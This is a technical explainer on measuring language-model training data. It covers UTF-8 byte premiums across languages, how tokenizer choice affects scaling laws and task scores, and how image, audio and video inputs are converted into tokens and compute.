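UTF-8 gives shorter codes to characters that come earlier in the Unicode list. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026) explains that two-byte codes cover at most 1,920 characters. That is far too few for the 20,992 characters in the main Chinese block or the 11,172 Korean syllables, which need three bytes each. Tamil and Georgian are small scripts, but their letters also take three bytes because they come too late in the list for two-byte codes. Totals would differ in another encoding such as UTF-16, where all of these characters and English letters take two bytes each.

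Three bytes per character doesn't mean three times as many bytes for the same content, since a Chinese character usually conveys more than a letter does. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, separate the two effects. The ratio they call a byte premium is parity, the bytes a language needs to express given content divided by the bytes English needs:

parity = (bytes per character ÷ English bytes per character) × (characters needed ÷ characters English needs)

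They measured it on translated texts, which hold the content roughly constant. For 188 languages they used NLLB, a large collection of sentence pairs, taking up to 100,000 pairs for each of 2,656 combinations of languages. They then fitted one number per language, so that dividing any two of the numbers gives the ratio between those languages. With two further sources, one of them translations of the Bible, they covered 1,155 languages. Some of the NLLB results are:

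| Language | Parity | English equivalent of 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.05 | 0.95 GB |
| French | 1.17 | 0.85 GB |
| Japanese | 1.32 | 0.76 GB |
| Russian | 1.82 | 0.55 GB |
| Hindi | 2.37 | 0.42 GB |
| Georgian | 4.34 | 0.23 GB |
| Burmese | 5.10 | 0.20 GB |

A developer that truthfully declares 1 GB of Georgian therefore has only about as much content as 230 MB of English. The same problem arises when developers plan their data. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026), which describes tokenizers for 101 languages, sets the amount of text per language in bytes and notes that how much content each amount holds depends on the language's byte premium.

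Some of the extra bytes are redundant. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the texts with gzip, a standard compression program, a parity of 4.0 fell to about 1.7. Developers who state a dataset's size should therefore give the uncompressed size, because readers who apply the usual parity figures to a compressed size will correct far too much.

Parity is fairly reliable for widely used languages. The values from NLLB, the Bible and FLORES-200 (a set of professionally translated sentences) correlate at above 0.9, and 100 lines of text per language pair are enough to get close to the full NLLB result. But some individual values look wrong. NLLB gives Irish a parity of 1.97 and Scottish Gaelic 0.99, although the languages are closely related and both use the Latin alphabet. Badly matched sentence pairs are a likely cause. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett,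 Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier measurement of 3.51 for Burmese, far below 5.10. Declarers who use parity would need to agree on one table of values, and figures for less common languages would still be rough.

### Why equally trained tokenizers treat languages differently

Tokenizers add a difference between languages on top of the one from UTF-8. One possible explanation is that developers train them on far more English than any other language, in which case more balanced training text would remove the added difference. The 2025 paper tested this by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. Every language had the same amount of text (300 MB), range of vocabulary sizes and software. The paper then counted how many tokens each tokenizer needed for translations of the same sentences.

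The counts still varied widely. Scaling the training text so that each language had the same amount of content, instead of the same number of bytes, made no detectable difference. Similarity between the training text and the test sentences was the best single predictor, accounting for 24% of the variation, but it turned out not to be an important cause. Retraining tokenizers for seven of the worst-affected languages on text that matched English in content changed the token counts by only about 1%.

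Two other changes helped much more. One was to give each language its own vocabulary size, since some languages need many more entries than others to reach the same token count. The other was to let tokens cross the spaces between words. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging anything, which limits how long a token can be in a language that uses many short words. Even after both changes, a text's length in characters and its number of bytes per character still affected the counts.

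So a developer can't assume that a carefully balanced tokenizer has the same T in every language, and the reference corpus needs a part for each major language. A high T also doesn't show that a tokenizer handles a language well. Shravan's tokenizer averages 7.95 bytes per token on Hindi and about 4.9 on English, but Hindi needs 2.37 times as many bytes for the same content, so each Hindi token holds as much content as 3.4 bytes of English. For this reason, Arnett and colleagues reject bytes per token as a way to compare compression across languages, though it remains the right figure for converting tokens to bytes within a language.

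### What happens when models train on different languages

Parity is a property of texts, and a model might not learn in proportion to it. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested this by training a separate set of models on each of six languages, including English. The models group bytes into tokens internally, so the researchers could set the number of bytes per token directly. They gave each model a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP and looked for the combination of model size, amount of data and bytes per token that produced the lowest loss in each language.

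They also trained on an artificial version of English, padded with dummy bytes to twice its length. This text has a parity of exactly 2.0, the same as their estimate for Russian, but the same grammar, vocabulary and subject matter as ordinary English. If the doubled English behaved like Russian, the number of bytes would be enough to explain the Russian results.

| Training text | Parity | Bits per byte | Bits per byte × parity | Best bytes per parameter |
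|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.960 | 0.96 | 62 |
| French | 1.2 | 0.795 | 0.95 | 58 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 0.602 | 0.84 | 61 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 0.564 | 0.90 | 76 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 0.461 | 0.92 | 96 |
| English, doubled bytes | 2.0 | 0.492 | 0.98 | 91 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 0.337 | 0.88 | 96 |

The raw bits per byte suggest that models predict Hindi almost three times as well as English. Multiplying by parity gives the bits a model needs for the content of one English byte, and most of the difference disappears: the highest and lowest values are then only 17% apart. Parity is therefore a good correction for comparing prediction error between languages, at least at this small scale. (The 70-billion-parameter example from earlier used about 63,000 times as much compute.)

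Parity works less well for deciding how much data a model needs. Doubling the bytes of English by adding dummy bytes raised the best ratio of bytes to parameters from 62 to just 91, close to the 96 for Russian. If only content mattered, the ratio should have doubled to 124. It may have risen less because these models spend some compute on every byte, including the dummy ones. Dividing the Russian and Hindi data by parity would correct too much, giving 48 and 37 bytes per parameter, well below the 62 for English.

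The differences shrank when the researchers trained models on all six languages together. They sampled each language in proportion to its parity, so the training data contained 2.6 times as many bytes of Hindi as of English. The best ratio was then between 69 and 78 bytes per parameter for every language and didn't rise with parity. This is probably the more relevant result, since most large models are trained on a mixture of languages. It suggests that raw bytes are adequate for judging whether a multilingual model had enough data for its size.

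The best number of bytes per token depended on the language in both experiments. When the models trained on one language at a time, the optimum was 3.7 for English, 5.7 for Russian and 8.1 for Hindi. The tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and EuroLLM use more bytes per token than the optimum for English and fewer for Hindi.

There is less evidence that parity helps predict what models can do. Arnett and colleagues (2024) tried to predict ten multilingual models' scores on five benchmarks, covering 22 languages, from each language's share of the training data. Shares adjusted for parity predicted the scores better than the reported shares did, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). Many other things affect benchmark scores, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

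### Choosing a unit

Each unit suits a different purpose:

| Unit | Advantage | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 bytes | The same for every tokenizer, and easy to check | Overstate the content of many non-Latin scripts, up to about fivefold | Declaring the amount of text |
| Characters | Don't depend on the encoding either | Understate the content of Chinese and Japanese | Comparing languages with alphabets |
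| Reference-tokenizer tokens | Fit scaling laws in the same tokens | Overstate languages the tokenizer covers badly | Predicting loss from such a law |
| Parity-adjusted bytes | Closest to equal content | Depend on uncertain estimates, and don't apply to code | Comparing multilingual datasets |

Whether bytes or characters give the more accurate count depends on the language. Russian letters take two bytes each, so a byte count overstates Russian by 82%, while a character count is about right because Russian and English need similar numbers of characters. Japanese has a byte parity of 1.32 with English, so a byte count overstates it by about a third. A character count would understate it by more than half, because Japanese characters take roughly three bytes each and the same content needs only about 0.44 times as many characters as English. Chiu gives the same warning about character counts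 for Chinese, where a single character carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

Parity-adjusted bytes avoid both errors, but they depend on a table of estimates, so two honest declarers could get different totals from the same text. The adjustment also has no clear meaning for code, which has no English translation for comparison.

Bytes are the best unit for a declaration because anyone with the text gets the same count. Readers can convert bytes to the other units, but only if the developer reports them separately for each major language and for code. Estimating compute still requires the original token count.

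The choice of unit can decide which of two developers seems to have more data. The two developers introduced earlier, with 15 trillion tokens each, had 60 and 75 trillion bytes of text. Suppose the first developer's text is all English, while 30 trillion of the second's bytes are Russian. With Arnett and colleagues' parity of 1.82, the Russian text is equivalent to 16.5 trillion bytes of English, and the second developer's total falls to 61.5 trillion. With Limisiewicz and colleagues' value of 2.0, the total falls to 60 trillion, which eliminates the second developer's 25% lead. If the comparison is about ability in English, the second developer has only 45 trillion bytes of English text, a quarter less than the first, though some of what its model learned from the Russian text may carry over.

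## Predicting text ability when tokenizers differ

The number of bytes shows how much text went into training, but a model's ability also depends on its size and on how much compute it spent on each byte. Take two invented models trained on English, called Coarse and Fine after their tokenizers:

| | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
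| Bytes per token (T) | 4.57 | 3.71 |
| Compute (6ND) | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Text | 69 TB | 56 TB |
| Compute per byte of text | 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP |

Coarse trained on 23% more text, while Fine used 23% more compute per byte. The declared counts alone don't show which difference matters more.

The right correction depends on the prediction:

| To predict | Use | Correction for the tokenizer |
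|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6ND | None |
| Amount of text | D × T | Bytes per token |
| Whether a model had enough data for its size | Bytes divided by parameters | Bytes per token |
| Loss on text | A scaling law, with the result in bits per byte | Bytes per token, plus an allowance for the tokenizer's efficiency |
| Task scores | Measured scores | No reliable correction |

Fine's 56 TB would be 12.2 trillion tokens with Coarse's tokenizer. That is the right number for the data term of a scaling law fitted with Coarse's tokenizer, but not for 6ND. There it would give 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 19% too low, because Fine processed 15 trillion tokens.

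Such a law would also predict that Coarse has the lower loss, since the models are the same size and Coarse was trained on more text. But the prediction doesn't account for Fine's extra compute per byte.

### Changing bytes per token without changing the model

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Limisiewicz and colleagues, whose multilingual results appeared in the previous section. In their main experiments, which were in English, they trained 988 models with "latent" tokenization and 320 with ordinary subword tokenizers. Training compute ranged from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest models had about 7 billion parameters.

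Developers normally change the number of bytes per token by changing the vocabulary, which also changes the number of parameters. Latent tokenization avoids this. The model reads and writes single bytes, but a small network first groups them into segments, and the large main network processes one segment at a time. A new segment starts wherever the difficulty of predicting the next byte exceeds a threshold. By adjusting that threshold, the researchers could set the average segment length to 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 bytes without changing the size of the model.

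The subword models used five tokenizers:

- one that makes almost every character a token (1.01 bytes per token)
- Llama 3's tokenizer, which uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), with 90% of its vocabulary disabled (3.71)
- the same tokenizer with 75% disabled (4.16)
- the same tokenizer in its original form (4.57)
- SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words (6.16)

For each compute budget and each value of T, the researchers trained models of many sizes. A larger model uses more compute per token, so it trains on less text for the same budget. Loss is high when the model is too small or has too little text, and lowest at an intermediate size. The researchers fitted a curve to find that lowest point, then fitted two scaling laws to the results.

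### The best amount of data is a number of bytes per parameter

The first law gives the best amount of text in bytes (B) and the best number of parameters (N) for a compute budget C:

B = B₀ × C^α × T^β

N = N₀ × C^(1−α) × T^(1−β)

Dividing one by the other gives the best ratio of bytes to parameters:

B/N = (B₀/N₀) × C^(2α−1) × T^(2β−1)

If α and β are both 0.5, the exponents on C and T in the last line are zero, so the best ratio is the same for every budget and tokenizer. If β were 1, the best number of tokens would be the same for every tokenizer, and developers could ignore bytes.

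The measured exponents are close to 0.5:

| | Latent models (95% interval) | Subword models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| α (compute) | 0.475 (0.467 to 0.483) | 0.501 (0.471 to 0.532) |
| β (bytes per token) | 0.479 (0.458 to 0.500) | 0.446 (0.387 to 0.506) |

If T doubles, the same text takes half as many tokens, which frees up half the compute. With β at 0.5, the best use of the saved compute is to increase both the text and the parameters by about 41%. The ratio of bytes to parameters stays the same, but the ratio of tokens to parameters halves.

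For English, the best ratio is about 60 bytes per parameter. It barely depends on the tokenizer, since the latent exponents imply that it falls by only 10% as T rises from 1 to 12. It may depend slightly on the compute budget, because the interval for α in the latent models excludes 0.5. At the estimated α, the ratio would fall by 29% for every thousandfold increase in compute. The subword models show no such decline.

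This changes the popular rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter from the Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al., 2022). At 60 bytes per parameter, the best number of tokens per parameter would be 59 for the character tokenizer, 16 for Fine's, 13 for Coarse's and 10 for SuperBPE.

There is better evidence that the ratio is constant than that it is 60 bytes per parameter. With Llama 3's tokenizer, 20 tokens per parameter would be 91 bytes per parameter. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (Tao et al., 2024) measured data in characters, and its fits imply a best ratio of 80 characters per parameter, excluding vocabulary parameters. An English character is nearly always one byte, so the three estimates range from 60 to 91 bytes per parameter. Differences in training data and methods could easily explain this range.

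Coarse was trained on about 690 bytes of text per parameter and Fine on about 560, far more than any of these estimates requires. Developers often train this way deliberately, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The first law shows that neither model is short of data, but not which has the lower loss.

### The best number of bytes per token

The second law predicts the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given budget and tokenizer, in bits per byte:

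L = L₀ × C^γ + E + F × ln²(T/T*)

where T* = T₀/C^δ

The first term shrinks as compute grows, because γ is negative. E is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses. The last term is a penalty that is zero when the tokenizer's bytes per token, T, equals the best value, T*, and grows as T moves away from T* in either direction.

| | Latent models | Subword models |
|---|---|---|
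| L₀ | 3,342 | 1,087 |
| γ | −0.206 | −0.181 |
| E | 0.703 | 0.680 |
| F | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| δ | 0.035 | 0.129 |
| T₀ | 18.2 | 1,577 |

For subword models, being off by a factor of two in either direction raises the loss by 0.058 × (ln 2)², or about 0.028 bits per byte. That is more than the 0.018 improvement for BPE from the last doubling of compute in these experiments.

Because δ is positive in both fits, the best number of bytes per token falls as compute grows. For latent models, it falls from 3.69 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.33 at 2 × 10²¹. For subword models, it falls faster, from about 4.1 to 2.8. But the researchers tested no subword tokenizer between 1.01 and 3.71 bytes per token, so the 2.8 figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

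Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that finer tokens help because the model uses more compute on each piece of text at inference. This also makes the model more expensive to run, so a developer might reasonably choose a coarser tokenizer than the one with the lowest loss.

### The price of a tokenizer in compute

A difference of 0.01 bits per byte means little to most readers. A more useful question is how much compute a developer would need to reach the same loss with ordinary BPE. The lowest losses that the researchers measured make this easy to estimate:

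| Compute (FLOP) | Characters (1.01) | BPE, 90% disabled (3.71) | BPE, 75% disabled (4.16) | Original BPE (4.57) | SuperBPE (6.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁰ | 1.0126 | 0.9254 | 0.9220 | 0.9186 | 0.9272 |
| 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.9556 | 0.8942 | 0.8916 | 0.8891 | 0.8976 |
| 1 × 10²¹ | 0.9253 | 0.8665 | 0.8658 | 0.8659 | 0.8763 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.9027 | 0.8466 | 0.8469 | 0.8479 | 0.8582 |

For SuperBPE at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the calculation is:

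1. SuperBPE's loss is 0.8582. Original BPE's loss is 0.8659 at 10²¹ FLOP and 0.8479 at 2 × 10²¹, so the matching budget lies between the two.
2. The position between them is (0.8659 − 0.8582) / (0.8659 − 0.8479) = 0.43.
3. Over a short range, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so the matching budget is 10²¹ × 2^0.43 = 1.35 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A developer using SuperBPE therefore needs about 1.5 times as much compute as one using BPE to reach this loss.

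The character tokenizer's loss of 0.9027 falls between BPE's losses of 0.9186 at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.8891 at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It is (0.9186 − 0.9027) / (0.9186 − 0.8891) = 0.54 of the way between them. Interpolating compute on a log scale, BPE would need 2 × 10²⁰ × 2.5^0.54 = 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same loss. Training on characters therefore takes about six times as much compute as training with BPE.

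The same method gives prices at smaller budgets. Each figure below is the compute that original BPE would need for the same loss, as a share of the compute actually spent:

| Tokenizer | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 12% | 17% | 16% |
| BPE, 90% disabled | 81% | 98% | 105% |
| BPE, 75% disabled | 91% | 100% | 104% |
| SuperBPE | 85% | 73% | 67% |

With Fine's tokenizer (90% disabled), a developer loses about a fifth of the compute at the smallest budget and gains slightly at the largest. SuperBPE gets steadily less efficient as the budget grows.

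The three BPE versions are practically tied, because the 4% and 5% gains are too small to trust. Near the top budget, an error of 0.001 in a measured loss is enough to produce a difference of about 4%. The researchers also describe these differences as small.

According to the first law, the best model for Fine's tokenizer has about 11% fewer parameters than the best one for Coarse's and trains on about 9% less text. A law based only on parameters and bytes would predict a higher loss for Fine's model, yet the measured losses are almost the same. Predicting loss from byte counts therefore exaggerates the advantage of a coarser tokenizer.

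### Why Tao and colleagues recommend larger vocabularies

Tao and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models with up to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters and vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 entries. They found that larger models should have larger vocabularies, which usually means more bytes per token. According to their fits, the best number of vocabulary parameters grows as the number of other parameters raised to the power of about 0.83. They estimate that Llama 2 70B should have had at least 216,000 entries instead of 32,000.

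They then tested the prediction on models with about 3 billion parameters. With 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 entries raised the average score on seven English benchmarks from 50.3% to 51.6%.

A larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily put much more text in each token, though. Tao and colleagues give a formula for tokens per character:

tokens per character = 0.0064 × ln²V − 0.1581 × ln V + 1.2047

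where V is the vocabulary size. It gives 3.9 characters per token for 32,000 entries and 4.4 for 216,000, so nearly seven times as many entries add only about 11% more text per token.

Limisiewicz and colleagues offer three explanations for the disagreement. First, a large vocabulary takes up much of a small model's compute but a smaller share of a large model's, and for that reason alone the best vocabulary size grows with the model. Second, ordinary BPE covers only about 3 to 4.5 bytes per token, too narrow a range to show losses rising on the other side of the optimum. Third, Tao and colleagues tested every model on passages with the same number of tokens, so coarser tokenizers got longer passages, where the later text is easier to predict because there is more context.

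Tao and colleagues adjusted each model's loss for how common its tokens are, and supported this measure by citing its 0.989 correlation with bits per byte. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed a confounding factor, the correlation fell to 0.057, and the two measures picked different vocabularies at every model size. The benchmark gains don't depend on the adjusted loss, but they cover only modest changes in vocabulary. A developer's declared vocabulary size therefore doesn't help much in predicting its model's loss.

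### English task scores

Lower loss is useful only if it predicts what a model can do. Experiments that test this keep different things equal. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) released 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, all trained on the same number of tokens and therefore on different amounts of text. Other researchers keep the text or the compute equal instead, so they are answering different questions.

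In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) trained models of roughly 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same English web text, using six published tokenizers with 32,000 to 256,000 entries. At the larger size, average scores on four reasoning benchmarks ranged only from 54.7 to 56.3. The smaller models' ranking on multiple-choice tests didn't reliably predict the larger models' ranking, so much of the difference may be noise. On summarization, five of the six larger models scored between 42.1 and 43.0, but the one with GPT-4's tokenizer scored 39.0.

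This suggests that, for English, the amount of text predicts task scores better than the number of tokens. It is consistent with the results of Chiu, who compared 22 released models and found that no measure of tokenizer quality predicted English benchmark scores after accounting for model size.

However, the six tokenizers had all been good enough for a published model. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) lists results for 15 tokenizers, with accuracy ranging from 32% to 38% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation. Random guessing would get 25%, so a poor tokenizer can matter even in English.

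Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, kept the compute equal and found a much larger effect. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, one with BPE and one with SuperBPE, using 1.7 × 10²² FLOP each:

| | BPE | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.46 | 6.09 |
| Training text, relative to BPE | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.7465 | 0.7482 |
| Average score on 30 tasks | 39.8 | 43.8 |

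The SuperBPE model was slightly worse than the other model at predicting text but scored 4 points higher on tasks, doing better on 25 of the 30 tasks. Ranking the two models by bits per byte would therefore have favored the one with the lower task scores.

Liu and colleagues think the explanation is that the two tokenizers differ in which tokens are hard to predict. BPE gets many easy predictions from common words such as "the" and "of", which SuperBPE often merges into longer tokens. SuperBPE makes fewer very bad predictions, and the tokens that decide a task score tend to be hard ones. When "the", "of" and "to" are excluded, SuperBPE's bits per byte are 0.02 lower than BPE's. But part of this reversal is probably automatic, because excluding easy predictions raises the average bits per byte, and BPE has about ten times as many of these three tokens.

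The gains are also concentrated in the 12 multiple-choice tasks, where they average almost 10 points. They average only 0.3 points on the other 18 tasks, which include open questions, arithmetic and coding. The BPE model may have encoded many of the answers without having learned to reply with the right option. It scored 55% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physics, which is barely above chance. Lotz and colleagues' models, with a third of the parameters, scored 74% to 76% under a method that compares the probabilities of the answer texts. So SuperBPE may have helped its model learn the multiple-choice format sooner, which would be a much smaller benefit than acquiring more knowledge.

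Limisiewicz and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. They compared a latent model with 3.3 billion parameters and 4 bytes per token to one with 6.7 billion parameters and 8 bytes per token. Both took about the same compute to train and run. The smaller model, with finer tokens, scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, and the larger one scored 68.6%. Models with 4 and 8 bytes per token did about equally well on easy science questions, but those with 4 bytes did better on harder ones.

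### Tasks in other languages

The choice of tokenizer matters more outside English. Lotz and colleagues further trained their English-trained models to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian or Chinese. At 2.7 billion parameters, the average error score ranged from 6.8 with the tokenizer of Aya 23, a multilingual model, to 9.6 with GPT-2's. The tokenizers ranked nearly the same at both model sizes, so these differences are unlikely to be noise.

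The small model with Aya 23's tokenizer had an error score of 8.7, which matched one of the 2.7-billion-parameter models and beat another. Its large vocabulary gave it 566 million parameters rather than 350 million, still about a fifth of the larger models' count. The experiment tested how well models adapt to languages they had hardly seen, so the effect could be smaller for a model trained on many languages from the start.

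Chiu also found that released models tend to score higher in languages where their tokenizer keeps more words whole. Developers who care about a language probably give it both more vocabulary entries and more training text, so the tokenizer may not be the cause of the higher scores.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison. Building the tokenizer from English text alone, instead of a balanced mixture, raised the average loss across 31 languages by 0.024 to 0.039 bits per byte. But the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with the English-based tokenizer probably trained on less text in other languages. This gives someone judging a declaration a reason to compare the number of training bytes in each language before attributing a difference in loss to the tokenizer.

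### Extrapolating to frontier budgets

Coarse and Fine each used 4,500 times as much compute as the largest models in Limisiewicz and colleagues' experiments, and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used 25,000 times as much as those models. The two laws are not equally reliable when extrapolated that far.

The first law is fairly safe for rough judgements. At 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the best ratio would fall from 60 to about 40 bytes per parameter if it drifted as it does in the latent models, and would barely change if it followed the trend in the subword models. Coarse and Fine each have at least nine times as much text as they would need at either ratio. The law would be less useful for a model with 50 bytes per parameter, which might have slightly too little data or slightly too much.

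The second law is much less reliable. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested it by fitting the latent version to budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP and predicting the losses at 2 × 10²¹. The typical error was 0.0086 bits per byte. This was better than the 0.0115 they got by assuming the best number of bytes per token never changes, but several times the 0.0013 gap between Coarse's and Fine's tokenizers at that budget.

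Liu and colleagues' models provide a check at about nine times the largest budget. For tokenizers with 4.46 and 6.09 bytes per token, the subword law predicts SuperBPE's loss to be about 0.03 higher. The measured difference was 0.0017. The check is rough because the models weren't the best size for their budget and the test text was different, but the prediction is almost 20 times too large.

At 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the predictions stop making sense:

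| | Latent fit | Subword fit |
|---|---|---|
| Best bytes per token | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| Fine's predicted advantage over Coarse, bits per byte | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Loss that more compute could still remove, bits per byte | 0.024 | 0.033 |

An ordinary text token can't hold less than one byte, so a best value of 0.95 is impossible. The subword fit also implies that Coarse could never match Fine, because the gap is larger than all the loss that more compute could remove. These fits aren't a sound basis for calculating how much extra compute a frontier developer would need because of a tokenizer. The estimate that SuperBPE needs 1.5 times the compute, for instance, applies to models trained with about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP at their best size.

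In smaller runs, with baseline models of 680 million and 1.9 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues compared SuperBPE and BPE at the same model size and compute. SuperBPE had the lower loss when the models had too little text and the higher loss when they had more than enough, and the gap widened with further training. Coarse and Fine both have far more text than the best ratio calls for, so these results suggest that Fine could match or beat Coarse at predicting English despite its 13 TB less text, though their tokenizers differ less than BPE and SuperBPE do.

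The two models would probably have similar losses. Training on 23% more text is not enough to call Coarse the more capable model. To rank them, a reader would need their bits per byte on the same test text and their scores on the same tasks.

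## Splitting tokens and compute between text, images, audio and video

When a declared total includes images, audio or video, a reader has to subtract those tokens before converting the rest to bytes. Their number depends heavily on the developer's settings, so the same photograph can become 256 tokens or 4,096. Compute is easier to divide, because training the main model takes about 6N operations for every token, where N is the model's parameter count.

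### How an image becomes tokens

One method turns pieces of the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers:

1. Resize the image so that it divides evenly into square patches.
2. Cut it up. A colour patch of 32 × 32 pixels contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.
3. Multiply those numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector of the same length as the ones the model uses for text tokens.
4. Put the vectors into the sequence, next to the text that goes with the image.

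In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used this method with 32-pixel patches, training their models on text and images together from the start. Other developers replace the single matrix with an encoder, a separate network that processes the patches before the main model receives them.

The second method uses a codebook, a learned list of typical image pieces. A separate network condenses the image into a grid of vectors, replaces each vector with a close match from the codebook, and passes on the match's ID number. *Emu3.5*, a model from the Beijing research institute BAAI, uses one code for every 16 × 16 pixels and a codebook of 131,072 entries. According to *Emu3.5* (2025), these entries share a vocabulary with 151,854 text tokens, so the model can predict the next piece of an image the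 same way it predicts the next piece of a word. Developers can also combine the methods. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) first learned from codes for images and audio, and its developers then added encoders that supply continuous vectors.

With either method, the number of tokens is the image's width divided by the patch size, times its height divided by the patch size. Halving the patch size therefore gives four times as many tokens. For an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels:

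| Setting | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, 14-pixel patches | 256 |
| 32-pixel patches | 1,024 |
| 16-pixel patches or codes | 4,096 |
| Four times as many codes as Emu3.5, as in its predecessor Emu3 | 16,384 |

The first row is the setting that *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) used for every image, whatever its original size. Some developers set a maximum instead. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 1,536 tokens per image when they tested their models, and shrank any image that needed more. Google lets Gemini users choose. Its programming guide, *Media resolution*, lists settings from about 280 to 2,240 tokens per image, with a default of 1,120.

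### How audio and video become tokens

Each audio token covers a short stretch of time. For Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba's Qwen team measures the strength of 128 frequency bands 100 times a second, and an encoder then reduces these sets of measurements sixteenfold, to 6.25 tokens a second (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). Other developers use a codebook of sounds. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses one with about 4,000 entries and represents each second of audio with 40 codes. Gemini uses 25 audio tokens a second at every setting.

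An hour of sound is therefore 22,500 tokens for Qwen3.5-Omni, 90,000 for Gemini and 144,000 for Khandelwal and colleagues' models. At the speaking rate assumed earlier, a transcript of an hour of speech would be about 12,000 text tokens.

Some systems describe each moment of sound with several codes. In the part of Qwen3.5-Omni that generates speech, the main network takes one step per moment, and a small extra module fills in the remaining codes. With a hypothetical eight codes per moment, counting codes would give eight times as many tokens as counting steps. For compute, developers should declare the number of steps the main network takes.

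Developers usually tokenize video by picking out frames and treating each one as an image. Gemini takes one frame a second by default, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation. At the default 70 tokens per frame, an hour of video is 252,000 tokens, or 342,000 with the soundtrack. At the high setting of 280 tokens per frame, the total with the soundtrack is about 1.1 million.

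A video's token count depends as much on the frame rate as on the size of each frame. BAAI's researchers divided videos into scenes, then took the middle frame of each short scene and sampled longer ones at regular intervals, for an average of 0.27 frames a second. Their 63 million videos last 6.5 minutes on average, or about 6.8 million hours in total. That would yield about 6.6 billion frames at their rate, or 25 billion at one frame a second.

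### Converting a billion images and a million hours

The public summaries described earlier give images and hours, so a reader has to assume a setting to get tokens:

| Data | Setting | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion images | 256 tokens each | 256 billion |
| 1 billion images | 1,024 tokens each | 1.02 trillion |
| 1 billion images | 4,096 tokens each | 4.10 trillion |
| 1 million hours of audio | 6.25 tokens a second | 22.5 billion |
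| 1 million hours of audio | 25 tokens a second | 90 billion |
| 1 million hours of audio | 40 tokens a second | 144 billion |
| 1 million hours of silent video | 1 frame a second, 70 tokens each | 252 billion |
| 1 million hours of silent video | 1 frame a second, 280 tokens each | 1.01 trillion |

Depending on the settings, a billion images produce between about 2 and 180 times as many tokens as a million hours of audio. Google's settings apply to the files that users send to Gemini. They are examples of realistic values, but Google may have used different ones in training.

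The Qwen team has published an actual split, for the main stage of multimodal training:

| Modality | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.92 trillion |
| Audio | 1.99 trillion |
| Images | 0.95 trillion |
| Video | 0.14 trillion |
| Video with audio | 0.29 trillion |

The team gives the total as approximately 4 trillion, though the rows add up to 4.29 trillion. Audio is the largest item even though this model uses only 6.25 tokens per second. At that rate, 1.99 trillion tokens is about 88 million hours, assuming the row contains only sound and the team used each recording once. With a tokenizer that makes 40 tokens per second, the same recordings would come to 12.7 trillion tokens, and the declared total would rise from 4.29 to 15 trillion with no extra data.

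Developers sometimes publish the mixture in samples instead of tokens, and the two sets of proportions can be very different. The models in *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) trained on images, video, audio and audio-visual clips in a sample ratio of 64:16:64:16, but the token shares were nearly equal because the video and audio-visual samples are much longer. Each of those longer samples must have held about four times as many tokens as an image or audio sample.

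### Dividing the compute

If one network processes everything, each modality's compute is 6N times its tokens, and the total is

C = 6N × (D_text + D_image + D_audio + D_video)

An outsider can calculate a model's total training compute without knowing how its tokens were split between modalities. Emu3.5 has 34.1 billion parameters and trained on about 13 trillion tokens, most of them from video frames and transcripts, so its pretraining took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP regardless of the split.

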